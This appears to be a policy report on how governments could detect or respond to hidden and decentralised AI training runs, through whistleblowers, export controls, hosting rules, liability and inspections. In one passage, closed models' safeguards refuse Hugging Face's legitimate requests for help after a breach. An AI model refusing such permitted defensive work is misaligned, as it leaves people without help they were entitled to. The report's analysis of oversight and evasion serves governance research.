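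The formula overestimates the risk if the people involved aren't independent or don't understand what they are seeing. A technician who repairs servers may not know that the servers are training a forbidden model. A state can also choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks, and staff may be unable to collect a reward offered in another country. Rahman therefore rates whistleblower programmes high against private groups but low against states.

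Paying informants has worked in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and Rahman reports that its programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer the same percentages for tips about illegal chip exports. It would also protect informants from retaliation and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Eastland reports that three chip bills are going into the defence package, but this isn't one of them.

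That act concerns smuggled chips, not secret training. A second bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former staff and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it without a full debate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

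Without such a law, an informant may have little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report lawbreaking. The federal rule that required reports on large training runs no longer exists, so an employee who revealed a secret run spread across many small sites might not be reporting a federal offence. Rahman recommends a separate programme to reward people who report unauthorised training, but this would make sense only once a law defined which training needs authorisation.

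### Purchases and cloud customers

Financial investigators could look for spending on the chips, buildings, electricity and wages that a run needs even when it is spread over many sites. Rahman expects purchases worth millions or billions of dollars to be easy to detect when private organisations make them in a market economy. The argument is strong for the $3.8 billion run, because few buyers spend that much on chips and few sellers could supply them. It is much weaker for the cheapest run, because $1.6 million is an ordinary order for a company or university. Investigators would then need another reason to look at the buyer, or a way to see that several buyers were working together.

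Each cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents from it, but not what the same customer rents elsewhere. A system for sharing these records could add up each customer's total, but it would have to identify the real customer behind each account. It would also give rival companies or a government sensitive information about who is building what. An authority could reduce this risk by collecting records of only very large rentals and keeping them confidential.

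The United States has begun to check some cloud customers, but for a different purpose. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the Commerce Department has since 19 November 2026 required a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. A data centre may also need a licence to start serving a Chinese company with chips it already has. The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department license remote use of the chips.

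These measures could make cloud companies learn more about who their customers are. They don't add up one customer's use across several providers, so a customer from a country the measures don't cover could still divide a training run among those providers. They also give the authorities no information about developers who use their own chips.

### Inspections at short notice

Inspectors can check a suspected site by visiting it before its owner can prepare. Rahman argues that finding even one site could provide evidence about the rest. With newer methods, training continues when some sites drop out, so the authorities would need to investigate the whole suspected network and inspect its sites at the same time. They might also find it hard to prove that the chips in one room were part of a larger run.

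The usual precedent is New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Each side completed all 18 on-site inspections it was allowed in the treaty's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Rahman says the inspections continued until 2022, but the two countries suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia formally barred inspectors in August 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Russia Suspends New START*) and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

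The treaty shows that rival powers can accept intrusive inspections for years, and that either side can end them. It is a less useful guide to finding small sites, because inspectors visited military facilities the treaty already covered. A few dozen visits a year would have almost no chance of finding an unknown room of servers without a lead from a witness, a purchase record or an intelligence agency.

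### When the evader is a state

Rahman accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined state, but argues that the measures together would restore the ability to detect secret training. If purchase records, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of exposing an operation, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time.

It is reasonable to assume that detection methods fail independently when the developer is a private company, because a company can't control the customs service, its former employees and the police. A government may control all three. It could falsify purchase records, silence witnesses and refuse inspections, so several methods would be likely to fail together. The combined chance of detection would then depend mostly on what that government can't control, such as foreign intelligence agencies and the foreign companies that make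 and sell the chips.

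## What can governments do if some training cannot be detected?

Even a government that adopts every detection measure will probably miss some training runs. How much this matters depends on what a hidden run adds beyond the strong models anyone can already download.

### What hidden training would add

Open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download, are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The engineer Sebastian Raschka found gaps of roughly two to six months at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier.

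Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier depend on the test. In May 2026, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. On cyber skills, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A gap of a few months can still mean a big difference in capability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

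Models trained over the internet are much further behind. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B performed about as well as a model that Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier. An attacker is therefore still better off downloading a model than training one in secret.

That could change if companies stopped releasing their best weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that Meta has moved from open to closed models, that Moonshot has tightened its licence terms, and that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models. But models already released would remain available, so hidden training would add little until it produced a model better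 than the last one released.

Hidden training would also matter more if a treaty held everyone else back. The earlier estimate was that a hidden $3.8 billion run would need 4.4 to 5 years of algorithmic progress to match today's frontier. It assumed that the compute needed falls threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this rate ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the wait would be only 14 to 16 months, though a treaty that also restricted research would lengthen it.

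### Limiting the supply of chips

Export controls can reduce how much compute a rival country or an evader obtains, even when nobody can see what the chips are doing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the controls also cover the machines used to make them.

Ansari points out that export controls depend on abilities they don't give officials. They would have to know who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips.

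Infrequent synchronisation makes it easier to combine chips over slow connections. In the Streaming DiLoCo simulations, ordinary data parallelism needs at least 100 gigabits per second between clusters, while Streaming DiLoCo needs at most 5. If those figures hold, a rule limiting these links to 50 gigabits per second would badly slow ordinary data parallelism but not Streaming DiLoCo.

Chips that share a replica still need fast connections, so Kryś and colleagues suggest that controls also cover the networking equipment within a node and the speed of a chip's memory. This would limit the size of the replica that a node could train efficiently. Pipelines with compressed activations might partly avoid this limit, but nobody has shown that they work for very large models.

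Barnett, who works at MIRI, would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them cloud access instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres that governments could track. Small companies and researchers would become more dependent on the biggest cloud providers, and open networks would lose many of the independent chip owners they rely on. Barnett would allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept future inspections.

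The main weakness of supply controls is that small runs need few chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on small sites would take about one in 5,000 of the world's frontier AI chips for 100 days, and no export control is strict enough to keep so small a share out of reach. Controls can also encourage the methods that weaken them. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that the controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to make decentralised training work.

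### Regulating companies by what they spend

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest instead that rules apply to companies that spend large amounts on AI, whatever the size of any one model. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

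Some researchers argue that training compute is becoming harder to define and less informative about a model's abilities. Regulators have to decide whether to count failed runs that a developer restarts, or the computing a model uses if it keeps learning after release. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities, however, would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

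Some risks also come from the company as a whole. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model. American law already regulates many banks as institutions, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

This approach works well for linked data centres, since a company's whole budget counts regardless of how many sites it has. It does little about the other forms of decentralised training. The hardware for Rahman's 10²⁵ run on small sites costs $31 million, about 3% of the proposed trigger. The $3.8 billion run might exceed the trigger, but a developer hiding the training would presumably hide the spending too.

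In an open network, contributors pay for their own chips, so there may be no single large budget to count. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. Lowering the spending threshold far enough to cover such groups would burden many ordinary start-ups, an outcome Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid. They don't propose using spending as the only basis for regulation.

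### Regulating the services that run models

A developer who trains a model in secret still needs hardware to offer it to the public. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving it uses at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download the model can't run it themselves.

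People can use an open-weight model through a hosting company instead of running it themselves. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, had open weights in August 2026. A government could require large hosts to test the models they offer, watch for misuse, and withdraw a dangerous model when ordered to. These duties would apply however the developer had trained the model.

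The US government already intervenes before some releases. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier models using criteria it hasn't specified. But the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Rules for hosts could fill part of that gap.

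They wouldn't stop an attacker who needs only one copy of a model, which may take just a few chips to run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Private users have to accept weaker models for now. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips match the performance of a frontier model within a year, so this gap offers only temporary protection.

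*Beyond Training* concludes that when many small deployments go undetected, governments would have to control the chips instead. Rules for hosts can thus limit mass use, but to limit private use, governments would still have to find the hardware.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability requires whoever causes harm to pay for it, so it can give developers a reason to be careful even if nobody inspects their training. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued those who failed to.

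A court can act only if someone traces the harm to a model and finds a developer with enough money to pay damages. A start-up with $10 million could pay just 2% of a $500 million claim. Requiring developers to buy insurance before they release a model would help, since the insurer would have its own reasons to check their safety work. But a developer working in secret wouldn't buy the insurance, and a foreign government is unlikely to pay a court judgment.

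Governments would also have to decide how to divide responsibility in open networks. If every contributor were liable for the whole model, careful people would stay away and the rest would have a reason to hide their identities. Making only the organiser liable would be simpler, but would encourage networks to operate without one. Liability is therefore most useful against established companies, which have assets and a reputation to protect.

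### Preparing for attacks

A government can also reduce the harm that a dangerous model could do, whoever trained it. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

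A gap of 4 to 7 months leaves defenders little time for this. They would have much longer with a model trained over the internet if it stayed years behind the frontier, so for now the time they have depends on the pace of open-weight releases.

Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Open models can also help defenders. @IT reports that when attackers broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, closed models' safeguards blocked the company's requests for help, so it used an open GLM model instead. The Next Web quotes a sceptic, Papadatos, who says attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

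AISI's tests may also overstate the danger to well-protected organisations, because its simulated networks have no active defenders. The tests covered only cyber skills, so they don't show how far behind open models are in biology.

Biological attacks involve more physical steps than software attacks, and @IT reports an argument that these steps create much higher practical barriers. Governments can strengthen those barriers by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and can limit the harm from an attack by detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures also help against natural diseases and people who don't use AI, so they are worth having even if hidden training never becomes a serious problem. They offer much less protection against a model that can act and copy itself without human help.

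### Supporting open networks, with conditions

Open networks need chips, which gives governments a way to influence them without a ban. A government could offer computing time to networks that register their runs, allow safety tests before release, and keep a way to stop training. Universities would be natural partners. Ball notes that most have no more than a few hundred chips each. Together, ten universities with 300 H100s each, running at 40% of peak speed, could carry out 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 weeks at 16-bit precision, or about seven weeks at 8-bit precision, ignoring any slowdown from the distance between them.

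Such a programme could widen access to AI development. It would also give officials experience with the technology and contacts among the people who build it.

The objection to public funding is that it would improve methods an evader could copy. Barnett's plan for restraining AI development would restrict research on distributed training for this reason. A government could fund safety testing and privacy protection instead of better compression, but others would still learn something from any successful large run. The funding conditions would also apply only to networks that wanted the help.

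### Waiting for warning signs

Governments could leave open networks alone until the danger is clearer. Kryś and colleagues say intervention may be unnecessary if these networks stay well behind the frontier and defences improve. Epoch AI doesn't expect such networks to reach frontier scale this decade.

Waiting works better if governments agree in advance on what would make them act. Useful warning signs would include:

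- An open network completes a run above 10²⁵ FLOP.
- An internet-trained model comes within a year of the best open-weight model.
- The main open-weight developers stop releasing their strongest models.
- Reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out, becomes the main source of new capabilities. Transformer identified this as a reason for concern in 2025.

Governments should plan a response to each sign. They might respond to the first by requiring safety tests for larger runs, and to the third by reassessing what hidden training adds.

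Barnett objects that there may be no clear warning before it is too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and a model's abilities are unknown until someone trains it. He thinks the spread of chips is hard to reverse and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible.

The possibility that some training cannot be detected is a stronger argument for tracking chips now than for restricting open networks now. Tracking takes years to set up, and chips that have already scattered are hard to recover. Today's open networks are small and public, so a government can impose tighter rules later if it keeps watching them.

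### How far each option reaches

| Option | Linked data centres | Open networks | Small-site training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Limit companies in restricted countries | Limit contributors in those countries | Raise costs but can't stop small runs |
| Rules based on company spending | Apply fully | Usually miss them | Miss cheap runs and hidden spending |
| Rules for hosting services | Apply fully | Apply if a large host offers the model | Apply only once the model has a public service |
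| Liability | Works best here | Depends on finding an organiser who can pay | Depends on tracing the harm to the developer |
| Cyber and biological defences | Reduce harm | Reduce harm | Reduce harm |
| Support with conditions | Little use | Influences networks that want help | No effect |
| Waiting for warning signs | Companies disclose some information | Public runs provide good evidence | Little evidence before harm occurs |

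Defences are the only measure that helps in every case, but they can't prevent every attack. Training at small sites remains the hardest kind to influence, so governments depend most on chip tracking, witnesses and intelligence there.

### An open network announces a run of 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a start-up announces that volunteers and paid contributors will train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B. It plans to use the same method and finish in 130 days.

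Officials could first check whether the plan is realistic. Covenant-72B's settings imply about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each node, so

nodes needed = 10²⁵ ÷ (130 days × 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) ≈ 207

That is about ten times as many nodes as the Covenant-72B run could use at once, and at least 1,650 B200 chips. If the new model were the same size as Covenant-72B, it would need about 23 trillion tokens of text. A start-up that couldn't say where it would get the chips and the text probably wouldn't finish on time.

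Training this way might also produce a weaker model than the same compute would in a single place. By Epoch AI's rough rule, using 207 replicas wastes almost two-thirds of the compute, so the model would be about as good as one trained in a single place with 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1-405B took. Better algorithms could make up for some of that loss, but the companies that release open-weight models can use those algorithms too.

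Before training starts, the European Commission could ask the organiser for its compute estimate and plans for safety tests. A run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP would be at the EU threshold, and any later reinforcement learning would push it above. The organiser would then have to notify the Commission if it planned to offer the model in the EU. The California and New York thresholds are ten times higher, so American officials would have to rely mainly on persuasion. They could offer computing time in return for tests and a reliable way to stop the run. They could also check whether any of the chips had reached their owners in breach of export controls.

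The most important decision for governments at this stage is when to stop a training run. Every node in this training method holds a full copy of the model, so about 200 groups would have the weights throughout the run. A later order could end the training but couldn't guarantee that everyone deleted their copies.

A body such as AISI could test the model after each quarter of the training run. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate versions of Covenant-72B, but this network should withhold its versions until the tests are complete. If a version showed cyber or biological abilities well beyond those of existing open-weight models, the organiser would pause the run. If the organiser refused, the authorities could turn to the network's other control points, such as its cloud storage and the companies that rent it chips.

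After training, testers should try the model with its safeguards removed, because users of open weights can remove them. If the model is no more dangerous than those already available, blocking its release would achieve little. If it is more dangerous, the organiser could delay publication while software companies fix the weaknesses the model has found. Hosts could refuse to offer the model and websites could take down the weights, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.
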